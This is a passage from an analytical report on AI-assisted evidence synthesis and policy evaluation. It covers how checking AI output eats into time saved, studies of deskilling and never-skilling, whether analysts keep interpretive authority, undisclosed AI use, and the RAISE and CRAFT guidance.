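A small test set gives an imprecise estimate of recall. If people label 200 documents and 4% are relevant, the test contains eight relevant documents. A model that finds six of them has a measured recall of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%. Narrowing it to between 65% and 83% would take about 100 relevant documents, which means labelling 2,500 randomly chosen documents, a quarter of the whole collection. Teams can reduce the work by deliberately adding documents they know to be relevant, but those may be the easiest to recognise.

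In the experiments behind the note, the models classified text well and scored highly on summarising and synthesising it, judged on relevance, coherence and faithfulness to the source. But World Bank and IFAD evaluators still found problems with completeness and relevance when models extracted information or synthesised texts. The note dates from May 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

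Comparing a model's output with human answers suits classification because people can agree on the right answers. For example, they can agree on which documents evaluate a tutoring programme, then count the model's mistakes, including the relevant documents it missed. This is one of the few ways to measure omissions. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group explains that it isn't always feasible to produce a human version of a summary or synthesis for comparison. Evaluators then have to judge the output directly. Only the check on relevance, which asks whether the model chose the most important content, might reveal an omission, and only if the evaluator knows the source.

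Interpretation is even harder to check. If two experts disagree about whether the certainty of the tutoring evidence is low or moderate, a team has no agreed answer to compare with the model's. The team can check part of the interpretation by asking narrower questions whose answers people can label, such as whether the trial reports drop-out and whether the confidence interval includes zero. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence justifies a national programme, and defend that judgement.

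### The time that checking takes

Checking uses up part of the time that AI saves. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter (an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours).

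About 44% of the scientists reported that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Codreanu and colleagues describe a shift towards physical experiments and validation, so checking AI outputs is only part of the shift. Evidence synthesis involves no laboratory work, so checking is a more likely bottleneck there. A team that can draft ten tutoring reviews in the time it once took to write one still needs people to check all ten.

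These figures are the scientists' own estimates. Hall points out that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. More importantly, time spent checking doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This suggests that they direct their effort sensibly. They may also have checked answers to the other two-thirds outside the chat, for example by opening a paper or rerunning an analysis.

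### Testing AI inside real reviews

The experiments on reliance mostly used members of the public, short tasks and AI that was wrong half the time. A *Study Within a Review*, in which reviewers carry out a real review in the usual way and test a new method alongside it, would better reflect how reviewers work. In a review of tutoring, for example, one team might screen studies and extract data by hand while another checks the output of an AI system. The organisers would then compare the trials each team included, the numbers they recorded, the effect they calculated and the hours they worked.

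A study that compares an AI-assisted review with a conventional review of the same question can expose omissions, because the conventional review lists trials and caveats that the AI-assisted version should contain. It also shows how many errors trained reviewers catch when a real publication depends on their work. Conventional reviews can contain extraction errors too, so when the two versions disagree, someone has to check the original trial to find out which is right.

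Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues recommend using the same protocol across several reviews and teams, because one review on one topic proves little. They cite a map of more than 1,000 studies of AI in evidence synthesis as of May 2026, but describe the research as highly fragmented, with different models and tasks and often small samples. Cochrane's large comparison of AI tools uses the Study Within a Review design.

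## How analysts may lose the skill to interpret evidence

To check an AI synthesis, an analyst must be able to read a trial report and spot its flaws. Few people learn this from a manual. For example, a new reviewer might rate a tutoring trial as sound, and then a colleague who rated it separately asks about the pupils who missed the final test. After a few such conversations, she checks for drop-out without being prompted. By her hundredth trial, she knows roughly how much drop-out is normal in schools. She needs that knowledge when a trial is borderline or when two good trials disagree.

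Most of those hundred trials were easy to rate, and an office would hand the easy ones to AI first. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on medical expertise, describes the same worry about doctors, that they lose "opportunities for repetition, correction, and consolidation" when a machine does part of their work.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. A failure usually means that something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. But after months of watching a screen, an experienced operator may have lost the skill to take over.

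Thinking skills, like manual control, weaken without use. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and according to Bainbridge an operator's understanding of a plant "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching without practice is not a substitute for this experience. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, but later operators will not have done so. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

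Suppose an AI system rates 190 of 200 tutoring trials and passes the ten doubtful ones to a reviewer. She then has to judge the hardest cases without the practice that rating the other 190 would have given her.

A plant operator may have minutes to act, whereas a reviewer can spend a day on a difficult trial, look up the guidance and ask a colleague. Losing skill might therefore slow her down without leading to a mistake. But she has no equivalent of the plant's alarms to warn her when a summary leaves out a trial's drop-out rate.

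### A simple model of skill

A small model shows how practice and forgetting might combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $S_t$ be a reviewer's skill in month $t$. Each month she loses a fixed share $d$ of it and gains an amount that depends on her practice $p$, where $p = 1$ means that she does all the work by hand and $g$ is what a full month of such work adds:

$$S_{t+1} = (1-d)\,S_t + g\,p$$

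Her skill stops changing when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, which gives a long-run level of

$$S^* = \frac{g\,p}{d}$$

Suppose an analyst loses 5% of her skill each month and gains five points a month from full practice. Her skill settles at 100 points if she does all the work by hand and at 50 if AI does half of it, so halving her practice halves her long-run skill. The table shows how skill changes for an expert who starts at 100 points and a newcomer who starts at zero.

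| Months | Expert, half practice | Newcomer, full practice | Newcomer, half practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 77 | 46 | 23 |
| 24 | 65 | 71 | 35 |
| 36 | 58 | 84 | 42 |
| 60 | 52 | 95 | 48 |

The expert is an example of deskilling, which is losing a skill, and the newcomer who gets half the practice is an example of never-skilling, which is failing to develop it fully. After a year, the expert still has three-quarters of her skill, so an office that tried AI for a year and tested only its senior staff would see a modest loss. The newcomer would have half the skill that her predecessors had at the same stage.

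Real learning is less regular. People probably learn more from the first ten trials than from the last ten, in which case halving practice would reduce their skill by less than half. They also tend to relearn things faster than they first learned them.

The model also assumes that checking an AI's rating teaches nothing. If it teaches a share $c$ as much as doing the rating oneself, the long-run level becomes

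$$S^* = \frac{g\,[\,p + c(1-p)\,]}{d}$$

With $c = 0.5$, the reviewer who does half the work by hand settles at 75 instead of 50. Much of the disagreement about deskilling is about the value of $c$. It is probably close to zero if she glances at the AI's rating and approves it, and much higher if she reads the trial and questions the rating.

### Experts who used AI

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at these centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least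 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Detection fell after AI arrived, but this design can't establish that AI caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors were busier, and their patients may have differed in ways that the adjustments for age and sex missed. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or something else may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Detection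 of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible for any loss of skills.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill the doctors had built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors lost concentration more than ability, and might recover quickly.

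A Norwegian trial gives some support to the idea that deskilling may be temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. Doctors in a Polish study of deskilling were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once people stop using AI altogether.

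A lasting loss is still possible. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI had also made no detectable difference to these doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one, and treats it as an early signal.

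Accountants do work that is closer to an analyst's. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system contained no AI and had worked reliably enough for a decade, so the study is evidence about automation in general. It also covered only one group and did not compare them with similar accountants who had kept working by hand.

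### Newcomers who learn with AI

People who rely on AI during their training may never develop the skills that experts risk losing. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, raised the possibility of this "never-skilling" among medical students in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025).

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects programmers' learning. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, an add-on for it. All of them built two small features with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding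 errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work. The AI group built the features only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers assigned AI access at random, so it very probably caused the lower scores. But the quiz came minutes after the task, so it measured what people had just learned, not what they would know after a year in the job.

People in the AI group also used it in very different ways:

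- Four who let the AI write everything averaged 39%.
- Four who kept asking it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%.
- Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI.
- Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%.

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked better questions.

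In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the seven less experienced doctors find more growths, but there was no clear sign that they learned to find more without it. They found growths in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they used AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the last figure was not significantly better than the first. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small lasting gain or loss.

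### Taking AI away after a few minutes

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

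| Task | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment selected people using a pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

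The reading experiment also used a pretest. It is the most relevant to analysts because they read for a living. Participants answered five practice questions on passages from materials for the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

Fifteen minutes of using AI is too short for anyone to forget how to read. The participants who had used it had missed some practice, and they may also have been less willing to make an effort once the help was gone. Their pay didn't depend on right answers, so they had little reason to persist. An analyst with a minister waiting for advice would try harder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

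Two earlier trials in education lasted longer. Bastani and colleagues found that secondary school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. Both trials studied people who were still learning the subject, so they are evidence of never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill in the first place.

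### What people report about themselves

Surveys cover more people and more ordinary work, but they measure skill poorly. Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers in 2025 about critical thinking with generative AI, and the workers reported making less effort. Gerlich's survey from the same year covered AI tools, critical thinking and the habit of handing mental work to a device. Liu and colleagues call this kind of evidence largely correlational. If heavy AI users think less critically, AI may be the cause, or people who dislike critical thinking may use AI more. Someone who puts less effort into a task may also still be able to do it as well as before.

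Surveys are better at showing which kinds of practice people give up. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers rated 26 activities and experiences with and without AI. They reported that with AI they less often searched and read documentation, stepped through code line by line or talked through problems with colleagues. They also said they lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do, but they reported almost no change in how often they solved hard problems independently or found and fixed bugs.

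This resembles Bainbridge's prediction, because the hard tasks remained while developers did less of the reading and discussion that prepares people for them. An evaluator might keep making the final judgement on a tutoring programme but stop reading the field reports. The evidence about developers comes from their own impressions, however, and people remember their working habits imperfectly.

### How close the evidence comes to analysts

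A convincing study of deskilling would take analysts who have used AI for months or years and test how well they read and judge evidence without it. The table compares the existing evidence with that standard.

| Evidence | Tested without the tool | Long use beforehand | Similar to judging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinta-Kahila's accountants | Yes | Yes, over ten years | Partly |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | Three months | No |
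| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | Several months | No |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Yes | No, minutes | Yes |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | No, about half an hour | Partly |
| Surveys of AI users | No | Varies | Partly |

None of these studies tested systematic reviewers, programme evaluators or policy analysts, though some papers warn that these groups could lose skill. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a literature review that Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril wrote for UKRI shortly before their team interviewed evaluators, warns of a possible "erosion of evaluator skills" but describes the evidence on AI in evaluation as sparse. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) says that policymakers' analytical and drafting abilities may weaken, both individually and across an institution. It cites other work on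 AI and skill but adds no measurements.

The claim that analysts lose skill is therefore an inference from other occupations, and it could overstate or understate the risk. Doctors doing colonoscopies get a laboratory report on what they removed, but a ministry analyst seldom learns whether she read the tutoring evidence correctly. She may therefore depend even more on colleagues who question her judgements, and AI could replace some of those conversations. But if she reads only two or three reviews a year, she has little practice to lose, unlike reviewers who appraise hundreds of studies.

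### Skills that move and skills that nobody misses

People who use AI also learn new skills. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of software developers, found that fluency with AI "behaved as a skill of its own", which seniority did not reliably predict. One participant's company already hires people partly on the quality of their prompts. An evaluator practises skills her predecessors did not have when she labels a test set, revises a prompt and estimates how many relevant documents the model misses. Some people therefore propose that evaluators take on the role of challenging AI drafts.

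The developers' result also counts against this reply. If fluency with AI is separate from engineering experience, an analyst can write excellent prompts without knowing that 20% drop-out might wipe out a small effect. The new skill also depends on the old one, because someone has to label the test set correctly by hand.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Scientific American's article notes that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, and most drivers accept that. AI now outperforms people on some expert tasks. Medical Economics reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 hospital and clinic physicians who reviewed 302 of them. If a tool were that much better than analysts at copying data such as sample sizes into a table, few offices would want to preserve that skill.

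Analysts need some ability to judge whether results justify a national programme, because without it they can't assess an AI's answer to that question. But they may acquire this ability through routine work. A reviewer who copies numbers from a hundred trial reports sees a hundred drop-out rates, and may learn to recognise an unusual one. None of the studies shows which routine tasks build judgement, so an office can't know which ones it can automate without weakening that judgement.

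AI may also teach. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI will augment doctors' abilities, partly by taking over repetitive work such as documentation and billing, though it accepts that doctors early in their careers are at particular risk. An AI tutor could give a trainee reviewer fifty old trials and comment on each of her ratings within seconds, which is more feedback than a busy colleague would offer. In the second fractions experiment, people who asked GPT-5 for hints later solved 76% of the problems alone, about as many as those who never had AI, while people who asked for answers solved 65%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. A tutor's comments are also only as good as its own appraisals, and in the test on breast cancer papers, the models were weakest at judging methods.

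### Ways to keep the skill

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical, but the paper does not test either idea. An evidence office could use its archive of finished reviews for similar practice. An analyst could appraise an old tutoring trial without AI, then compare her rating with the published one and read the reasons for it.

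No one knows how much practice would be enough. In the model above, a reviewer who wants to stay at 80 points must do 80% of the work by hand if checking teaches nothing, or 60% if it teaches half as much as doing the work. Either would use up most of the time AI saves. If the first few trials done by hand each month contribute most to maintaining a skill, much less practice could be enough.

Analysts who write a draft before consulting AI, a form of cognitive forcing, would practise interpreting evidence as part of their ordinary work. But the experiments on that method measured whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they keep their skills. Budzyń and colleagues list the method among the remedies for deskilling that researchers should study.

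Restricting AI to hints has better support. In a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm that the ordinary version did to students' later results, though the trial covered only school maths.

According to Rodman, some medical schools have considered a stricter rule that would ban AI for the first years of training. For colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, giving AI to trainees first, because trainees find more growths with it and experienced doctors don't. Both positions are reasonable, since a ban protects future patients while giving trainees AI protects current ones. An evidence office faces a milder version of this choice. A junior analyst's first brief on tutoring will probably be better with AI, but if she writes it alone, a senior colleague can correct it.

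Fourie and colleagues advise institutions to keep the capacity to work without a language model, but an office that sees only AI-assisted briefs can't tell whether it still has that capacity. It would see a decline if its analysts appraised evidence without AI two or three times a year and it marked their work against published ratings. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, says in the June 2026 article that Scientific American reprinted that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

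## Who decides what the findings mean when AI writes the synthesis

An analyst can keep her skills but stop using them to decide what the evidence means. If an AI draft calls the tutoring results "promising" and she sees no reason to change the word, the ministry will take it as her judgement, even though she never considered "mixed" or "weak".

Jacob (2026), in *Beyond the Hype*, warns that evaluators could hand much of their interpretive authority to AI without anyone deciding that they should. The article describes four pitfalls that together shift attention and judgement to the tool. It illustrates this diagnosis with examples, some hypothetical, and with other people's research, but doesn't measure how much authority evaluators have given up.

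### The four pitfalls

The *illusion of infallibility* is the belief that output which looks precise must be right. One of Jacob's examples is a model that predicts which pupils will drop out of school and is right 85% of the time. A model with that average can still be much less accurate for some groups, and a wrong prediction may leave a pupil without the help she needs.

Few people seem to think AI is infallible. Four in five respondents to the APPAM survey saw accuracy as a barrier to wider use of AI, and Italian policymakers disliked fully automated syntheses. But an analyst with an hour left may accept a draft she has doubts about, so the tool's interpretation could replace her own. Jacob cites a study in which telling users how uncertain AI results were helped to reduce overconfidence, though the analyst would still be short of time.

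The *black box trap* is that evaluators can't retrace how a model reached its output, whereas they can check an odd total in a spreadsheet by reading the cell's formula. In a hypothetical example from Jacob, two evaluators give ChatGPT the same report and prompt but receive summaries with different emphasis and even different key messages. This is plausible, because repeated runs of other AI research tasks do differ.

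Two human summaries would differ too, but their writers could argue about the differences. One might explain that she put the reading results first because the ministry's last programme had failed on reading. With two AI summaries, the evaluators would have to judge for themselves which was better. In practice, an evaluator usually sees only one summary and doesn't learn that there was a choice to make.

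*Distortion of reality* concerns what a system treats as relevant. An algorithm might score an employment programme only by how many participants have a job after six months, and leave out their well-being and sense of autonomy. Jacob points out that developers often choose such measures without consulting evaluators. Language models add a bias towards the English-language, North American text that dominates their training. Jacob accepts that human evaluators also simplify, especially when time is short or something is hard to measure. The tests of AI summaries support part of this argument, since many models dropped details of who took part in a study and where.

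The *fairness blind spot* is the risk that AI reproduces inequalities in its data while appearing objective. Jacob cites a study by Mashhadi and colleagues, which found that algorithms estimating park visits from social media images systematically undercounted children and non-white visitors. A city that planned playgrounds from those counts would build too few. But the software classified photographs, so the study can't show how often AI summaries of evaluations have a similar fault.

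Each pitfall makes the others worse. An evaluator who trusts a polished draft has less reason to ask how it was produced, so she is less likely to notice whose experience is missing. The final step in the argument, that these pitfalls lead to a loss of authority, has the least evidence. A ministry will still credit the evaluator named on the report, even though the interpretation may have come from a model, a developer's choice of measure or a colleague's prompt.

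Evaluators may also lose authority for reasons unrelated to AI. *A Roadmap for the Future of Evaluation in an Unsettled World* (Jacob, Brousselle and colleagues, 2026) describes how populism, polarisation and distrust of experts have weakened the standing of evaluation findings.

### Why interpretation involves values

Even an AI-written synthesis with no factual errors would depend on a judgement about what matters. The table shows invented results, in standard deviations, for two tutoring programmes that cost the same.

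| Programme | Poorest fifth of pupils | Other pupils | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Programme A has the larger average effect, but it leaves the poorest pupils slightly worse off. Let a gain for one of the poorest pupils count $w$ times as much as the same gain for another pupil. The value of each programme is then

$$V_A = 0.8(0.20) + 0.2w(-0.05) = 0.16 - 0.01w$$

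$$V_B = 0.8(0.05) + 0.2w(0.30) = 0.04 + 0.06w$$

Programme B is better if $w$ is greater than about 1.7. The ministry cannot learn from a trial what weight to use. Anyone who writes "A works better" has set $w$ to 1, perhaps without noticing. A human reviewer who reports only averages also sets $w$ to 1, but a minister can ask her why and she can change her mind. If a model writes the sentence and the analyst leaves it in, possibly nobody has thought about the weight.

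Evaluators make many choices like this. They decide whether a small loss in reading matters if the programme was meant to improve maths, and whether to report the views of pupils who quit. One evaluator may judge a programme a success because it reached its enrolment target, while another may judge it a failure because a cheaper programme would have done the same.

Jacob gives the example of an AI summary of a programme involving Indigenous communities. The summary seems neutral but might omit the historical, relational or territorial background needed to understand the programme. For instance, an evaluation might report that few families came to tutoring sessions at a school, and explain that many distrust the school because of how it treated their grandparents. If the summary keeps only the attendance figure, it is accurate but makes the families look uninterested. The ministry might then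 send them reminders when it should have moved the sessions to another building.

A human summariser in the capital could leave out the same explanation, and Jacob doesn't show that models do so more often. But if fifty offices use the same model, it may leave the same thing out of all their briefs, whereas fifty people probably wouldn't all omit it.

Picker, a British charity that works on patients' experience of care, compared four AI systems' accounts of the 2024 NHS Adult Inpatient Survey with the survey's own findings. The systems generally got the headline results right and largely kept the patients' perspective. Qualitative findings and inequalities were more open to reframing, and the systems consistently gave some aspects of patients' experience more attention than others. Their accounts differed, so using several systems might reduce the risk that every account omits the same things,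 but it would not help with topics that all of them neglect.

### Undeclared use and the client's incentives

Readers are unlikely to question a model's choices if they think a person made them. Jacob uses the term "shadow AI" for using AI at work without telling clients or colleagues, for example to summarise documents or draft a report. Jacob attributes this partly to embarrassment, as some evaluators feel that AI is too easy or conflicts with professional standards. A consultant who has worked on UN evaluations for several years writes in a GPPi commentary that most external evaluators already use AI, "sometimes for more than they say". This is one insider's impression, and no survey can reliably measure AI use that people prefer to hide.

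A client who hires an experienced evaluator is paying for her judgement. If the evaluator doesn't declare her use of AI, the client can't tell which conclusions she reached herself and which she kept from the AI's draft.

She may have a financial reason to keep quiet. A consultancy on a fixed fee keeps whatever it saves by using AI, and a client who knew about the saving might ask for a lower price. There is also pressure to advertise AI. Jacob describes consulting firms that present it as a sign of rigour and modernity when they compete for work. A firm could still advertise AI in its bid without disclosing which parts of the final report a model drafted.

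Clients also influence who decides what the findings mean. Jacob says that the World Bank and the American aid agency USAID were among the first to encourage evaluators to use big data and, later, AI. Jacob argues that clients share responsibility for the risks because they set the standards and incentives. A client who wants the usual report in half the time and for half the money has more or less decided that AI will write some of it, even if the contract doesn't mention AI.

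Clients may also have little reason to object to a flattering draft. The consultant's second commentary, ALNAP's *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Where Can (Human) Evaluators Add the Most Value?* (2026), cites research from 2023 to claim that UN evaluations were becoming more positive even before AI. It predicts that AI will speed up this trend, because models move towards consensus, copy the promotional tone of policy documents and take stated intentions at face value. The prediction rests on the consultant's experience. If it is right, AI would favour the organisation under evaluation, which often also pays for the report.

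### Letting AI draft and evaluators attack

The same consultant nevertheless wants evaluation offices to use more AI. GPPi's commentary proposes that the offices stop paying external evaluators to review programme documents. They already collect most of these documents and could synthesise them with AI at little extra cost. External evaluators would then start from the finished review and act as "critical challengers" who look for holes, develop other hypotheses and find what the review missed.

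This could strengthen human judgement. Evaluators would spend less time collecting material and more time arguing about what it means. The office's own staff would know the evidence better and could ask sharper questions. An evaluator whose job is to find faults in a draft also has more reason to look for them than an analyst who has to finish a brief.

ALNAP's commentary adds that analysis needs more human involvement than before, for example in workshops where people with relevant experience pick the early findings apart. It also proposes that evaluators stay involved after the report, with follow-up at three and six months. The consultant estimates the costs as follows:

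| Type of evaluation | External working days | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical global UN evaluation today | 100 to 120 | €100,000 to €150,000 |
| With AI, for learning | 50 to 65 | €50,000 to €80,000 |
| With AI, to meet a formal requirement | 20 to 30 | €30,000 to €45,000 |

An evaluation for learning would include 15 to 20 days of follow-up, leaving roughly 35 to 45 days for everything up to the final report. Whether that is enough for a serious challenge depends on how good the AI review is, and the consultant doesn't report a trial of the model.

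For the challenge to work, evaluators need the documents behind the draft, the prompts and a list of what the office left out, as well as the draft itself. They should also read some of the documents and write down their own hypotheses before they open the draft. Otherwise, they may correct its details while accepting its main message.

Independence is a harder problem. An outsider currently produces the first account of what the documents show, but the proposal gives that job to the organisation that commissioned the evaluation and may also have run the programme. Without intending to mislead, its staff could prompt the AI for "achievements and lessons learned" and get a review that mentions few failures. The organisation would then be using AI to decide what the findings mean. To prevent this, the contract could give evaluators the right to reject the review and to publish their disagreement.

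The proposal could also weaken the skill it depends on, because most of today's evaluators learned to find flaws in a review by writing reviews themselves.

Finally, the office has to spend the savings on the challenge. ALNAP's commentary warns that organisations may keep the money and end up with cheaper, more automated evaluations that fewer people use. It accepts that follow-up makes sense only where an organisation really wants to learn.

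The consultant would also replace online surveys and many interviews with AI interviewers, after testing one and finding it patient and professional. An AI interviewer chooses which answers to follow up, so it affects whose experience reaches the report. GPPi's commentary makes an exception for people affected by a programme, particularly in places with little technology. It recommends that human researchers, ideally from the country itself, interview them because of concerns about trust, consent and power.

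### What the rules require

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the health evidence organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence jointly hold authors accountable for everything in a synthesis, including the decision to use AI. Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", from the choice of studies to the plain-language summary. Authors generally don't have to declare help with spelling, grammar or structure. This distinction is sensible, but a model asked only to improve the wording could still alter a finding by changing "mixed" to "promising".

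The position applies to people who publish with the four organisations, so it doesn't cover most ministry analysts or consultancies. Jacob notes that professional evaluation associations have ethical guidelines but no specific guidance on AI yet. UN evaluators have had AI guidance since 2025, when the United Nations Evaluation Group issued a set of principles.

The four organisations support a more detailed framework called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), which consists of three papers. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, recount that it began with a survey that drew 164 responses and now has more than 30 authors. As Cochrane explains, the guidance released in March 2026 sorts uses of AI into five categories:

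- **Acceptable for use:** reviewers may use the output directly if they account for its limitations.
- **Human verification required:** a person must check the output, which typically means reading all of it.
- **Requires validation within the review:** reviewers may rely on the tool if they test it in their own review and it performs well enough.
- **Exploratory and supplementary use:** the output is a starting point that people rewrite extensively, or an addition to the usual method.
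- **Not acceptable for use:** the output has such serious limitations that nobody should rely on it.

In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng advises reviewers to verify the output of any tool that uses a language model, or to validate the tool in their own review, because these models are black boxes. There is no agreement on how well a tool must perform, but Cochrane has set limits for its own comparison of AI tools. The organisers will drop a screening tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant records, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that found 90%, with an interval from 85% to 94%, would therefore be dropped. The limits cover screening, data extraction and ease of use, but not interpretation.

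Thomas and Hair title one of their slides "Summarisation is not synthesis". *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, the software company Nested Knowledge's own reading of RAISE, expands on this. On that reading, reviewers shouldn't use AI to interpret results or to summarise across studies. Synthesis involves deciding whether studies can validly be combined and testing whether the result is robust, and a language model does neither when it condenses text. This reasoning fits a chatbot better than a system such as AutoSynthesis, which selects studies and calculates a pooled effect. The guide also places AI-written text about overall findings in the exploratory category, so a reviewer could apparently start from an AI interpretation if she rewrote it thoroughly. Nested Knowledge sells review software, including one of the tools in Cochrane's comparison, and stresses that RAISE has not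 endorsed its reading.

Fourie and colleagues propose five principles for policymakers, called CRAFT: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means that an institution makes its own choice of model, data and task instead of accepting a vendor's defaults. Fairness means that policymakers ask at each stage whom the model has probably under-represented and look for sources elsewhere. An official who did this with the attendance figures from the tutoring programme might call the community before drafting her advice. Transparency requires fuller disclosure as the model's role moves from wording to substance. Fourie and colleagues disclose that a language model helped them collect and synthesise their source material, and state that they verified all the claims. They do not test whether the principles change what policymakers do.

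### Whether a person can answer for reasoning she didn't do

CRAFT requires a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed to. The Cochrane rules also keep responsibility with the authors. This responsibility may not mean much if the person can't reconstruct how the model reached its conclusion.

Flemyng describes human oversight as essentially a conscious and justified decision to use AI. Reviewers meet the requirement if they choose a tool responsibly, show that it won't compromise the review and report its use. They don't necessarily have to read every decision the tool makes. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz give the example of a review for national policy under heavy time pressure. The tool could screen the titles and abstracts itself if it performs well enough and people can audit its decisions.

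A reviewer can reasonably take responsibility for screening done by an AI tool if the tool's accuracy has been tested. A doctor can act on a blood test without understanding its chemistry because the laboratory has checked the test against samples with known results. In the same way, a reviewer can rely on a tool that found 97 of 100 relevant records in her own review. If a minister asks why a tutoring trial is missing, the reviewer can give the tool's error rate and look the trial up in the log.

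She can't answer for an interpretation in this way, because there is no agreed right answer to test the model against. If the minister asks why the evidence is "promising", she has to give reasons, such as the size of the effect, the number of pupils who dropped out and the value the ministry places on helping the poorest. She has to hold these reasons herself and be able to defend them without relying on the draft, whether or not they match what happened inside the model.

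A decision-maker who reads the AI's conclusion first may accept it and find her reasons afterwards. If the synthesis calls a set of mixed trials "promising", she can usually find support for that in the trials, but she could have found as much for "disappointing". It would help to write down her own conclusion before reading the AI's, and to have a colleague argue for a different one.

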